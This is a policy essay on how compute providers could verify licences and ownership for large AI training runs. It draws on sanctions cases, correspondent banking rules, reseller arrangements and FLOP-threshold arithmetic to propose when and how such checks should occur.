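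The exemption became permanent in August 2026. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but FinCEN will delete the information it has collected about Americans.

Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued in October (Singh, 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*). They argue that the government cannot repeal a law by making a rule. They also asked the court to stop the deletion, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started. The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the act itself (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency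 Act Challenges*), so the law still stands, but the register covers almost no American companies. Even the full register would not have helped compute providers, because only authorities and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions could consult it.

EU countries also keep registers of beneficial owners. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that opening them to everyone violated the owners' privacy. Several countries closed theirs to the public within days, but banks kept their access. A 2024 directive also gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including companies that want to check a future business partner for links to money laundering. A provider checking an AI licence would not clearly qualify, so a licensing law should explicitly give it access.

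Britain's register remains public, but for years the registrar accepted whatever companies entered. Compulsory identity checks began only in November 2025, and they prove that a named owner exists but not that this person owns the company. Commercial databases combine registers with stock exchange filings and news reports, and can trace a chain of ownership through several countries in seconds, but a false entry in a register usually ends up in the database too.

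Researchers have found large gaps in the records. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no documents at all. The experiment predates many reforms, but later findings are not much better. FATF's April 2022 review found that about half of countries had adequate laws on identifying beneficial owners, but only 9 percent applied them effectively. Advani and colleagues (2023) examined 152,000 properties in England and Wales owned by overseas companies. A year after Britain created a register for such companies, the public still could not find out who was behind about 70 percent of the properties.

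### GVA Capital and the nephew

Ownership records can mislead even when they are accurate. In 2016 senior managers of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, twice visited the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov in France to offer him an investment in an American company. He put in $20 million, according to OFAC (2025). From then on GVA dealt with his nephew, who passed on the wishes of "the Investor". The money came from Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership owned by a British Virgin Islands company, which was owned by Heritage Trust in Delaware.

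OFAC listed Kerimov in April 2018. GVA then obtained a legal opinion that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned 50 percent of it. The opinion also warned GVA not to involve Kerimov in any sale, even indirectly, but GVA tried to sell the investment in 2019 and 2020, consulting his nephew both times, and tried to distribute the shares in 2021. OFAC rejected the opinion's conclusion, finding that Kerimov had kept an interest in the trust, and fined GVA about $216 million, the legal maximum.

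A better database would probably not have prevented this. The nephew was not on the SDN list until November 2022, and no listed person owned the trust on paper. But GVA's managers had met Kerimov and knew whose money it was. The sales staff who negotiate a large compute contract may also know who makes the decisions, so a provider's compliance team should ask them before it buys another database.

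OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) draws on this case and others like it. Another oligarch, Vladimir Potanin, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations, each benefiting one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations. The guidance's warning signs include transfers to relatives, a price well below market value, a sale just before or after a sanctions listing, and vague answers about whether the blocked person is still involved.

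The law firm Davis Polk objects that this undermines the 50 Percent Rule. Companies valued the rule because it gave a clear answer, whereas OFAC now expects them to weigh all the circumstances if a blocked person once had a stake. Davis Polk adds that many of the warning signs have innocent explanations and that OFAC does not explain how to clear them. The criticism is fair for a bank with thousands of corporate customers. But GVA's managers did not need to weigh subtle signs, because they knew that the nephew spoke for Kerimov.

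### Ownership rules for chips and chatbots

The Commerce Department's Entity List used to have no equivalent of the 50 Percent Rule for sanctions. Restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, so the company could set up a new foreign firm and order through it. BIS had to add such firms one by one. It listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

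The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS copied OFAC's threshold so that exporters could reuse the ownership checks they already did for sanctions.

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. BIS suspended it on 10 November, after a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS made the extension without considering the public comments on the rule, which it has left for later rulemaking. While the suspension lasts, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can still buy American goods unless another restriction applies, such as the remote-access rule's test of where a company's ultimate parent is.

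In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stopped serving companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. It said that companies from these places had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, and that their governments could compel them to share data. The policy, which no law required, shows that a technology company can write an ownership rule into its terms of service. However, Anthropic has so many customers that it can hardly investigate each one as closely as a compute provider could investigate 40 customers.

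Two partners in a joint venture often own exactly half each, so it matters whether a rule applies at "50 percent or more" or "more than 50 percent". The Affiliates Rule uses the first threshold and would cover the venture if one partner is on the Entity List. Anthropic uses the second, so a Chinese partner's half share falls just short, though Anthropic could still refuse the venture on the ground that it is under Chinese control.

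None of these rules would have stopped Sophgo from ordering the TSMC chips that ended up with Huawei, unless Huawei secretly owned Sophgo, which nobody has shown.

### Who is training the model

Several companies often take part in one training run. A subsidiary may sign the contract for the chips, its parent may pay, a partner may supply data, and a fourth company may own the finished model. A licensing law has to specify which of them counts as the trainer.

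The signatory is the easiest to identify, but if only the signatory needed a licence, an unlicensed developer could get a licensed company to sign. The payer is a poor choice because investors fund many projects that they do not run. Data suppliers are too numerous, and most have no say in what the developer does with their data. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This definition works well for products, but a developer needs a training licence before it has anything to sell, and it may never sell the model.

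The best test is probably who can decide what the run does and who will control the model's weights. Staff who choose the data and the training method can make a model dangerous, and whoever holds the weights can use the model afterwards or pass it on. If one company directs the run and another holds the weights, the licence should name both and make both responsible, so that neither can blame the other for a missing safeguard.

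Ownership is a weaker guide for AI training licences than for sanctions. OFAC wants to keep money from blocked persons, and a shareholder's claim on a company's money roughly follows the size of the stake. But an investor with 60 percent of an AI developer may never see the model's weights, while a partner with 5 percent may have a contractual right to a complete copy. The EU's control criterion about using a company's assets would suit an AI law better, provided it covered only rights to the weights themselves. Otherwise, every customer of a chatbot would count as controlling its developer.

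### Why a ban should spread and a licence should not

A ban on a developer should extend to its subsidiaries. Otherwise the developer could set up a new company and start again, as listed companies could under the old Entity List rule. A licence should cover only the organisation that receives it, because that organisation has shown the licensing body that it can secure its systems, test its models and stop a training run when something goes wrong. Owning a subsidiary does not give the subsidiary those abilities.

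Suppose a licensed developer and a banned developer each own half of a joint venture. If 50 percent ownership passes on both bans and licences, the venture is both banned and licensed. If it passes on only bans, the venture is banned.

If a licence passed to whoever owned its holder, a banned developer could take over a small licensed company and train under its licence. OFAC's specific licences avoid this because, according to OFAC and OFSI, they cover only the licensees they name and cannot be transferred. An AI training licence should lapse when control of its holder changes, unless the licensing body has approved the new owner.

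Developers would reasonably object that large companies sign contracts through local subsidiaries for tax and employment reasons, and that licensing each one separately would be pointless paperwork. The licensing body could address this by listing subsidiaries on the parent's licence. The parent would have to prove that its security team, testing procedures and power to stop a training run also cover each subsidiary. Proving this might take a few days for a subsidiary that uses the parent's staff and systems, and much longer for a newly acquired company that still has its own.

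### Six questions for one training run

Suppose a British developer called Halden has a licence for one run of up to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its subsidiary in Singapore asks a provider for 8,000 H100s for 45 days to train a medical model. At full speed those chips could perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time, so the run is within the limit. An investment company called Corvus will pay the bill, which is $17.3 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a hospital group will supply data. The model will belong to a joint venture owned 40 percent by Halden, 35 percent by Corvus and 25 percent by the hospital group.

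| Question | Where the provider could look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the licence, and is it the company signing the contract? | The licence register and the contract | Halden holds it, but its subsidiary is signing |
| Who can start, change or stop the run? | Administrator accounts and the employers of the people using them | The subsidiary's staff |
| Who pays, and with whose money? | Bank details and funding agreements | Corvus |
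| Who supplies the data and code? | The project description | The hospital group and Halden |
| Who will receive the weights, including checkpoints? | The partners' agreement and requests to transfer files | The joint venture, and Corvus has a right to a copy |
| Who owns or controls each of these companies? | Registers, shareholder agreements and commercial data | Orrin, a banned developer, owns half of Corvus |

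The provider should refuse the order because the subsidiary is not on Halden's licence and nobody has shown that Halden's safeguards apply in Singapore. A provider that only looked up the licence number would accept the order, since the number is genuine and the run is small enough.

Corvus is a more serious problem. If a ban extends to any company in which a banned party owns at least 50 percent, Orrin's stake makes Corvus a banned company, and the provider is not allowed to take its money. The joint venture passes the same test because Corvus owns only 35 percent of it, which gives Orrin an economic share of 17.5 percent. But a check of ownership alone would miss that Corvus would receive a full copy of the weights, so Orrin could obtain the model without training anything itself.

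Halden could rescue the project by paying for the chips itself, buying out Corvus and cancelling its right to a copy. It would then have to ask the licensing body to add the subsidiary and the joint venture to the licence. The hospital group would not need a licence, since it neither directs the run nor receives the weights. The provider should still check the group's name against the list of banned developers.

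The provider is well placed to collect most of these answers. It can see which accounts control the chips, where the payment comes from and where the customer wants to send its files, none of which appears in a company register. But the licensing body should decide whether a subsidiary's safeguards match its parent's, because it has already examined the parent and could demand documents from both. If the customer's answers conflict with what the provider sees, for example because the administrators turn out to work for Orrin, the provider should hold the order and pass the evidence to the licensing body.

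## Customers behind customers

The provider in the Halden example could see who ran the chips and who paid for them because Halden's subsidiary was its direct customer. If the subsidiary had gone through a reseller, the provider might have seen only the reseller's name. Banks often face this problem with foreign payments, because their customer is another bank.

### One payment through four banks

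The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) describes a $10,500 payment from a Mr. Big, who banks with Bank A in Brussels, to a Mr. Small, who banks with Bank B in London. The invoice is in dollars, so each bank uses a correspondent bank in New York.

Bank A can pass one payment order containing both men's names along the chain of banks. Or it can send the order straight to Bank B and separately tell its New York correspondent to transfer $10,500 to Bank B's correspondent. Bankers call the second method a cover payment, because the transfer covers what Bank A owes Bank B. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009), banks mostly use cover payments to avoid delays caused by time-zone differences and to save money. Bank B can credit Mr. Small's account before the dollars arrive.

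Until November 2009, the message to New York used a format called MT 202, which had no place for the customers' names.

| Method | Bank A, Brussels | Bank A's correspondent, New York | Bank B's correspondent, New York | Bank B, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order passed along the chain | Both customers | Both customers | Both customers | Both customers |
| Cover payment before November 2009 | Both customers | Banks only | Banks only | Both customers |
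| Cover payment since then | Both customers | Both customers | Both customers | Both customers |

The New York banks could not compare Mr. Big and Mr. Small with the SDN list, because they never saw either name. The banks in Brussels and London could screen both men, but their own countries' lists might be shorter than the American one. If OFAC alone had listed Mr. Small, he would probably have received his money.

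### Names that went missing

Lloyds TSB, a British bank, removed the names and addresses of customers and banks from payment messages so that filters at American banks would not detect them. Finextra's *BIS releases new cover payments guidelines* reported that the US Justice Department imposed a $350 million penalty on the bank in January 2009. BNP Paribas later paid far more for similar conduct. Better matching software in New York would not have helped, because the messages no longer contained the names.

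In 2007 the Wolfsberg Group and the New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, agreed on standards for payment messages. Under these standards, banks should not delete or alter information, or choose a message format, to stop another bank from detecting that information. They should also answer other banks' questions about the parties to a payment and encourage their correspondent banks to follow the same rules.

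SWIFT, the network that carries most messages of this kind, introduced a new format for cover payments, MT 202 COV, on 21 November 2009. It has fields for the sender and the recipient, and SWIFT rejects a message if either is blank. Banks in the middle do not have to verify what the fields contain, and need only a method for finding entries that are obviously meaningless or incomplete, according to the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, OTS and NCUA's *Transparency and Compliance for U.S. Banking Organizations Conducting Cross-Border Funds Transfers*. Banks also kept using the old MT 202 for transfers on their own account, so a dishonest bank could still use it for a customer's payment. But the bank could no longer call this normal practice, and an investigator could compare the message to New York with the one to London.

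### Checking the bank instead of its customers

A large correspondent bank may serve thousands of other banks, known as respondents, and it cannot investigate all their customers. FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) states that it does not have to. The correspondent investigates the respondent, and asks about a particular customer when a payment looks odd. Confusion about whether correspondents had to investigate respondents' customers was one reason some banks closed correspondent accounts.

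Under FATF's Recommendation 13, the correspondent must find out what business the respondent does, how well its home authorities supervise it, and whether they have investigated it for money laundering. It must also assess the respondent's controls, settle which bank is responsible for what, and get senior management's approval before opening the account. The respondent's customers can use "payable-through" accounts directly, for example by writing cheques. For these accounts, the correspondent must also be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can hand over the information on request.

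Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law, imposes similar duties on American banks. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* explains that a bank must compare an account's activity with what it expected when it opened the account, but does not ordinarily have to examine every payment. The bank must look harder at a respondent with an offshore licence, which forbids it to serve people in the country that issued it, or with a licence from a country that the authorities consider a money laundering risk. If such a respondent's shares are not publicly traded, the bank must identify every owner of 10 percent or more.

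The New York bank must also find out whether other foreign banks use the account through the respondent. These "nested" banks may be small banks that cannot get their own American account. The New York bank did not choose them and may not know they exist. Warning signs include payments to countries where the respondent has no known business, and far more payments than a bank of its kind should have.

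Section 313 forbids accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Due Diligence for Correspondent Accounts and Private Banking Accounts* (2011) defines physical presence as a fixed address in a country that has authorised the bank to operate, where the bank employs at least one person full-time, keeps operating records, and is inspected by the authority that licensed it. Shell banks that belong to a supervised banking group are exempt. American banks must also take reasonable steps to ensure that no respondent lets a shell bank use its account. They can meet this duty by obtaining a certificate from the respondent every three years, unless they have reason to doubt it.

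Most of the other information comes from a standard form, the Wolfsberg Group's questionnaire, which grew from 28 questions to 110 in its 2018 version, according to Sayre (2018). The group's *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2023) asks whether a bank allows "downstream relationships" with domestic banks, foreign banks and money transmitters, and whether it has procedures to identify them. The respondent's head of correspondent banking and its head of financial crime compliance or money laundering reporting must both sign. The group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* recommends updating the answers every 12 to 18 months. Because the respondent is describing itself, the form is a starting point for questions and cannot prove that the respondent's controls work.

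The US government can also make a respondent's access to dollars depend on its cooperation. The Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General may demand records from any foreign bank with a correspondent account in the United States, including records it keeps abroad. If the foreign bank refuses and does not win a court challenge, either official can notify its American correspondents. Each then has ten business days to close the account and, as FFIEC explains, risks a penalty of up to $25,000 a day if it does not. The government can also exclude a whole country's banks. The 2011 regulations barred nearly all Burmese banks from American accounts. If an American bank learned that a respondent was using its account to serve those banks indirectly, it had to end that service.

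### Resellers and sub-leases

Compute also reaches its users through other companies. The table describes the usual position in four arrangements, although contracts and technical set-ups vary.

| Arrangement | Who knows the user | Who can see the usage | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company rents a building or servers from a data-center owner | The cloud company | The cloud company in detail; the owner sees mainly electricity use | The cloud company for one user; the owner for the whole cloud company |
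| A reseller sells a provider's compute under its own contract | The reseller | The provider, for each account | Either, but the provider may hit several users who share an account |
| A developer sub-leases chips it does not need | The developer | The developer; the provider sees only that the chips are busy | The developer for the sub-tenant; the provider for the whole lease |
| A managed training service trains a model on a customer's data | The service company | The service company, including data and settings; the provider sees the total | The service company for one job; the provider for all its jobs |

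Suppose a reseller rents 10,000 H100s from a provider for 30 days, and training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP need a licence. A single customer using all the chips at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and would need a licence. If the reseller instead divided the chips equally among five unrelated customers, each could perform about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and none would need one. The provider bills the reseller $14.4 million either way. Like the New York banks before 2009, it knows the size of the transaction but not the names of the customers behind it.

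A sub-lease is harder to notice because the provider may already have checked the original customer. If a licensed developer finishes early and lets another company use its chips for the last two weeks, the provider sees the same account and similar activity. The only visible changes may be new administrators and a new destination for the files.

Managed training is the easiest to supervise, because the service company runs the job itself and can stop it without disrupting anyone else. Heim and colleagues count a company as a compute provider if its customers can use the hardware flexibly, but not if it only offers access to a finished model. A managed service falls between the two. A licensing law should cover it when the customer can take the model's weights, because the customer then gets the same result as if it had rented chips.

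The November 2026 remote-access rule also covers compute that a data center provides indirectly, so operators already have reason to ask about a reseller's Chinese customers.

### How Microsoft lost sight of its customers

Microsoft had this problem with software. Between July 2012 and April 2019, it and its subsidiaries in Ireland and Russia sold or activated licences, or provided related services, for sanctioned customers. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations, worth $12.1 million. Of these, 1,252 involved the sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, 54 those on Cuba, 30 those on Iran and 3 those on Syria. More than 100 blocked persons benefited.

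Microsoft often sold through partner companies in Russia. Its Russian subsidiary helped find customers and negotiate bulk agreements, the partner agreed the final price and signed the contract, and the Irish subsidiary billed the partner once a year. The customer then downloaded the software and activated it with a product key, partly through servers in the United States. The partners did not always give Microsoft the names of these customers, even though Microsoft was providing them with a service.

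Even when Microsoft had the names, its screening missed many of them. The system did not combine the addresses, names and tax numbers that Microsoft held in separate databases. It missed companies owned by blocked persons but not listed by OFAC, common variations of listed names, and names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. In a number of cases, Microsoft also failed to rescreen existing customers promptly after the SDN list changed.

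Some Microsoft employees in Russia deliberately evaded the company's checks. After Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, an oil and gas company that OFAC listed in 2014, employees placed the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes seven sales in 2016 and 2017 involving two organisations on the Entity List. Employees placed orders for one, a state body involved in building the Kerch Bridge to Crimea, in the names of unlisted parties. For the other, United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds Russian warships, they added licences to the agreements of unlisted affiliates.

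Microsoft discovered the violations in its own review and reported them. It examined thousands of past transactions and hired more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read the correspondence. OFAC found no evidence that managers in the United States had known about the violations, and settled for $2,980,265.86, about a quarter of the value of the sales. The Commerce Department imposed $624,013 but credited $276,382 of that for the OFAC settlement, which brought the combined total to about $3.33 million.

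Microsoft closed the blocked customers' accounts, deactivated their keys, and dismissed or disciplined the employees involved. It reduced the number of Russian resellers and vetted those it kept. Until the company stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022, a special desk had to identify the final customer and the beneficiary before approving a Russian service contract. Microsoft also began collecting data from a customer's first contact and screening it continuously, rather than only at each sale. A new team, working in 16 foreign languages, researches possible matches.

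Microsoft could have cut these customers off all along, because they depended on its servers and keys. A compute provider has even more control over a reseller's customers, because they cannot use the chips at all without the provider. The pseudonym also suggests that when a provider refuses a large order for lack of a licence, it should report the refusal to the licensing body, so that the same project cannot quietly return through a reseller.

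### Who should check the end customer?

A licensing law could let compute providers rely on a reseller's checks, as a correspondent bank relies on those of the respondent bank it serves. The reseller already knows its customers, so the provider would not have to repeat the work. But correspondent banking depends on the respondent having a banking licence, a supervisor and an American account that it fears losing. A reseller may have only its account with the provider. FATF also holds a correspondent bank ultimately responsible for any checks it relies on, and requires it to be satisfied that the other bank is regulated and will supply copies of its evidence without delay.

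A reseller whose customers log in to the provider's machines is more like a payable-through account, where FATF expects the correspondent bank to be able to identify the final user. The same requirement would be a reasonable minimum for compute providers.

The law could instead require every large order to include the end customer's name and licence number, all the way to the company that controls the chips. This would be the equivalent of the MT 202 COV. The provider could look up the licence number itself and, unlike a New York bank, would have time to investigate. If the provider in the earlier example had 40 large customers through resellers as well as 40 of its own, the 417 hours would still allow about five hours for each.

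Resellers would object that the provider could use the names to take their customers. The provider could promise to keep sales staff away from the data, but a small reseller might not believe it. Instead, the reseller could give the full details to the licensing body, which would send the provider a confirmation stating the permitted amount of compute and the expiry date. American providers would still have to keep blocked persons off their machines, so the licensing body would need to screen the customer and report any match to the provider.

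A reseller could still lie, claiming that its 10,000 chips serve five small customers when they serve one large one. The provider could check for this by giving each end customer a separate account and limiting the connections between those accounts, since chips working on the same training run have to exchange data constantly. Separate accounts would also let the provider cut off one customer without stopping the other four.

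Forbidding resale above the threshold looks simpler. Any developer who needed a licence would have to sign a contract with the company that controls the chips. This would remove the middleman from the most important cases, but smaller cloud companies that rent their servers would lose their largest customers to the owners of the hardware. The provider would also still need to know how the reseller had divided its chips to tell whether the reseller was obeying the ban.

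Requiring end-customer data is therefore the best general rule. Providers could rely on a reseller's checks for customers well below the threshold. A ban makes sense for resellers who refuse to identify their large customers or to admit inspectors, much as American banks may not open accounts for shell banks. The deadline for cutting off such a reseller would have to be far shorter than the ten business days banks get. In two weeks, 10,000 H100s at full speed can perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to pass the assumed threshold.

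### When the developer owns the chips

A bank that sends its own money abroad needs another bank to receive it, so at least one outsider sees the payment. But a company that trains a model in its own data center, as Google and Meta can, needs no outside help during the training.

Heim and colleagues would give such a company the same duties as any cloud company. Egan and Heim had suggested that large companies might monitor and record their internal use in the same way, but left the question to further research.

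These duties would not provide an independent check when the developer is also the provider, because the developer would be reporting its own usage. Heim and colleagues want providers to check on developers partly because developers have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves.

The company could give the decision to staff who do not answer to the research team. Microsoft's compliance staff are now independent of sales and report directly to senior management. Such a unit could stop researchers who started a large run without permission, and it would at least record who approved what. It probably could not stop a run that the chief executive wanted. Microsoft's American managers, by contrast, had not known about the forbidden sales, as far as OFAC could establish, and had good reason to end them once they found out.

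Someone from outside has to check these companies, and occasional visits would not be enough, because a company with 500,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in under six hours. The licensing body would need continuous readings from the systems that assign chips to jobs, and inspectors with the right to compare those readings with the machines. A landlord or electricity supplier could tell that a site was busy, but not whether it was training a model or answering users' questions.

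The authorities could make future chip deliveries conditional on this access. A company that refused would lose something it needs from outsiders, as a foreign bank does when it loses its correspondent account. Even a company that designs its own chips, such as Google, relies on a foundry to make them. But the threat would work slowly, and a company that already had enough chips for the training run it wanted might finish it before complying.

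## When to check a training run

A bank has to check a payment before the money leaves, but a training run has no single equivalent moment. The run may grow beyond the chips the customer first ordered, and every checkpoint it produces is a usable model. A licensing law therefore has to specify when the provider must check for a licence.

### How long a run takes

The amount of computation in a run follows from four numbers:

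total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. It is usually well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second (about the speed of an H100), and runs them at 40 percent utilisation. Together they perform 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second and take about 145 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million.

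Now suppose the licensing threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the provider adds up past use and asks for a licence when the total reaches it. The provider would ask on day 145, when the model has already had all that training. Stopping the run on day 130 would be little better, because the developer would keep a checkpoint that has 90 percent of the training and is probably almost as capable.

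Egan and Heim expect most customers to fix the total amount of compute in the contract, but some to buy more as they go. They therefore want providers to monitor use continuously and start the KYC process before a customer reaches the threshold. European law requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

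It would be better to start the check when a set number of days remain before the run reaches the threshold, such as 60, than at a fixed share of the threshold, because clusters differ so much in size. Halfway to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the developer with 20,000 chips has 72 days left, but a developer with 200,000 has only a week. The provider can calculate the days remaining by dividing the remaining FLOP by the customer's daily use. With 60 days as the trigger, the check on the smaller cluster would start on day 85. The larger cluster needs only about 15 days in total, so its check would start before the run begins.

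The provider may not know the utilisation, which varies widely. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model for legal and news work, applies the same formula, which the European Commission (2025) included in its guidelines on AI models. The report's estimates of utilisation range from 35 to 85 percent across stages of training. The larger of its two models took 87,842 chip-hours, or 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on those estimates. The same chip-hours would give 2.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at 30 percent utilisation throughout, and 7.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> at 100 percent.

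A provider that sees only the bill should probably assume the chips ran at full speed. This never undercounts, as long as the provider uses the chip's peak speed for the fastest number format it supports. It also gives an early warning, because at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per chip, the 20,000 chips appear to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on day 58 rather than day 145. The developer could then use its own logs to prove that the true figure was lower.

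### Total computation or speed

The remote-access rule of November 2026 does not require this arithmetic because its threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP measures speed. For 8-bit operations, the threshold equals 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, a customer at the threshold would need about five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A provider can apply a speed threshold before the customer has computed anything, because it only has to know which chips the customer will get, not their utilisation or what the customer did last year. A speed threshold also covers inference, where a developer can make a finished model more capable by using more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* points out that thresholds on training compute do not cover inference.

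The threshold measures only speed, however, so it also catches a drug company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend. It misses developers who are willing to train more slowly to stay under it. No one would wait five years, but a customer just under 12,000,000 TPP could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over six months, and the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in 19 days.

Raising the speed threshold would exempt the drug company but let larger runs through. With a threshold of 200,000,000 TPP, or about 12,600 H100s, a customer just below it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 116 days. No threshold both exempts ordinary customers and stops a developer willing to wait a few months.

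A threshold on total FLOP catches a developer who trains slowly, and it corresponds more closely to the capability of the finished model. But someone has to keep the count for months, across every account and provider the developer uses. If the developer changes providers partway through and nobody passes on the total, the count starts again from zero.

The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include thresholds for both computing speed and total FLOP. Licence checks work best when they use both. The provider can use speed to decide which customers to watch and how soon it must act, and total FLOP to decide whether those customers need a licence.

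### From the contract to the end of the licence

The table shows when a provider could check a training run, using the run on 20,000 chips as an example. Each day those chips sit idle costs $960,000.

| Moment | What the provider knows | Cost of a wrong stop | Nearest counterpart in a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer, the number of chips, the rental period and the stated purpose | A delayed start; the provider can still rent the chips to others | Opening an account |
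| Allocation of a large networked cluster | Which chips the customer gets and how they are connected, and so their top speed | $960,000 a day, if the customer is already paying | Granting a credit limit |
| A set fraction of the threshold, or a set number of days before it | Chip-hours so far and the likely date of crossing | $960,000 a day | Comparing a balance with the credit limit |
| Renewal or expansion | Actual use, compared with the stated purpose | A gap in the run, and perhaps the loss of the chips to another customer | Periodic review of a customer |
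| Restart from a checkpoint | The new order, but not the computation already behind the checkpoint | A few days' delay; the checkpoint is safe | Screening a payment that has come back |
| Licence expiry | The date, from the first day | Nothing, if the developer renews in time; otherwise $960,000 a day | The end date of an OFAC licence |
| Licence revocation | A notice from the register, perhaps without reasons | $960,000 a day until someone corrects the mistake | Rescreening customers when the list changes |

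Mistakenly stopping a licensed run does about as much harm on day 20 as on day 120, because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume. But failing to stop an unlicensed run becomes more serious every day, because the model keeps improving. The provider should therefore do its slowest and most careful checks at the start, when it can spend two weeks on ownership and contracts without leaving chips idle. After that, it mainly needs to repeat the register lookup.

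Providers should check again when they allocate chips, because months may pass between the contract and the first job. In that time the customer may have changed owners or its licence may have lapsed. Egan and Heim note that customers usually specify in the order how the chips should be networked, so the provider learns this without looking at any code or data. The networking matters because five thousand chips connected as one cluster are better suited to a large training run than the same number spread over ten sites.

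During the run, the most useful banking practice to copy is the credit limit. A bank approves a card's limit once, and its system refuses any purchase that would exceed it. A provider could enter the licence's FLOP allowance in the same way, warn the developer at 80 percent, and stop the job at 100 percent unless the licensing body had raised the allowance. Adding chips to the cluster would not change the allowance, but the run would use it up sooner, so the provider should recalculate the date it will run out whenever it adds chips.

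Egan and Heim would also have providers watch for warning signs, such as a customer buying more compute than its stated project should need. They would have providers check a customer again when a contract change takes it over the threshold.

The check at restart is the easiest to forget, as it was for the bank that screened a payment on its way out but not when it came back. Suppose a developer brings a new provider a checkpoint that has already taken 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The remaining 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take the 20,000 chips about two weeks. The new provider would see a medium-sized job, well below the threshold, and couldn't tell from the file how much computation had produced it. Each provider should therefore report its share of a large run to the register, so that the register has the model's total even if the developer changes provider. A developer would have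 to make a false declaration to conceal the earlier work.

Expiry and revocation need different treatment. Everyone knows the expiry date in advance, but training runs often overrun because chips fail. If a licence expires on day 140 of a 145-day run, the licensing body should be able to extend it automatically, provided the developer is still within its FLOP allowance. A revocation usually means something has gone wrong, so the provider should stop the run as soon as it learns of the revocation.

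The remote-access rule was much more lenient toward existing business. Besides the 90 days for existing customers, it gave qualifying shipments in transit 30 days to arrive, as Morrison Foerster explains. In 90 days, the 20,000 chips would perform 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than half of the run. A new training-licence law might have to give existing customers a grace period, but it should at least bar them from starting new runs during that period.

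### What belongs to a run

So far "the run" has meant one continuous job, but developers now train a model in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning then trains it on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data for training.

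Until about 2024, a law could have counted only pre-training and missed little. Since then, leading developers have moved from ever larger pre-training to large amounts of reinforcement learning, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Kourabi and Patel (2026) also report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading companies are concentrating on reinforcement learning.

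The companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the best figures come from smaller or more open projects. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the whole development of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning took 17 percent of 8.34 million chip-hours, experiments included. The researchers separately counted another 4.9 million chip-hours for generating synthetic data, which ran on a different supercomputer with different chips.

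For *Thomson*, reinforcement learning made up 44 percent of the computation added to an existing model, Qwen3.5-397B, including the chips that ran the scoring models. The total excludes Qwen3.5-397B's own training. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 took more compute in reinforcement learning than in the pre-training of its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

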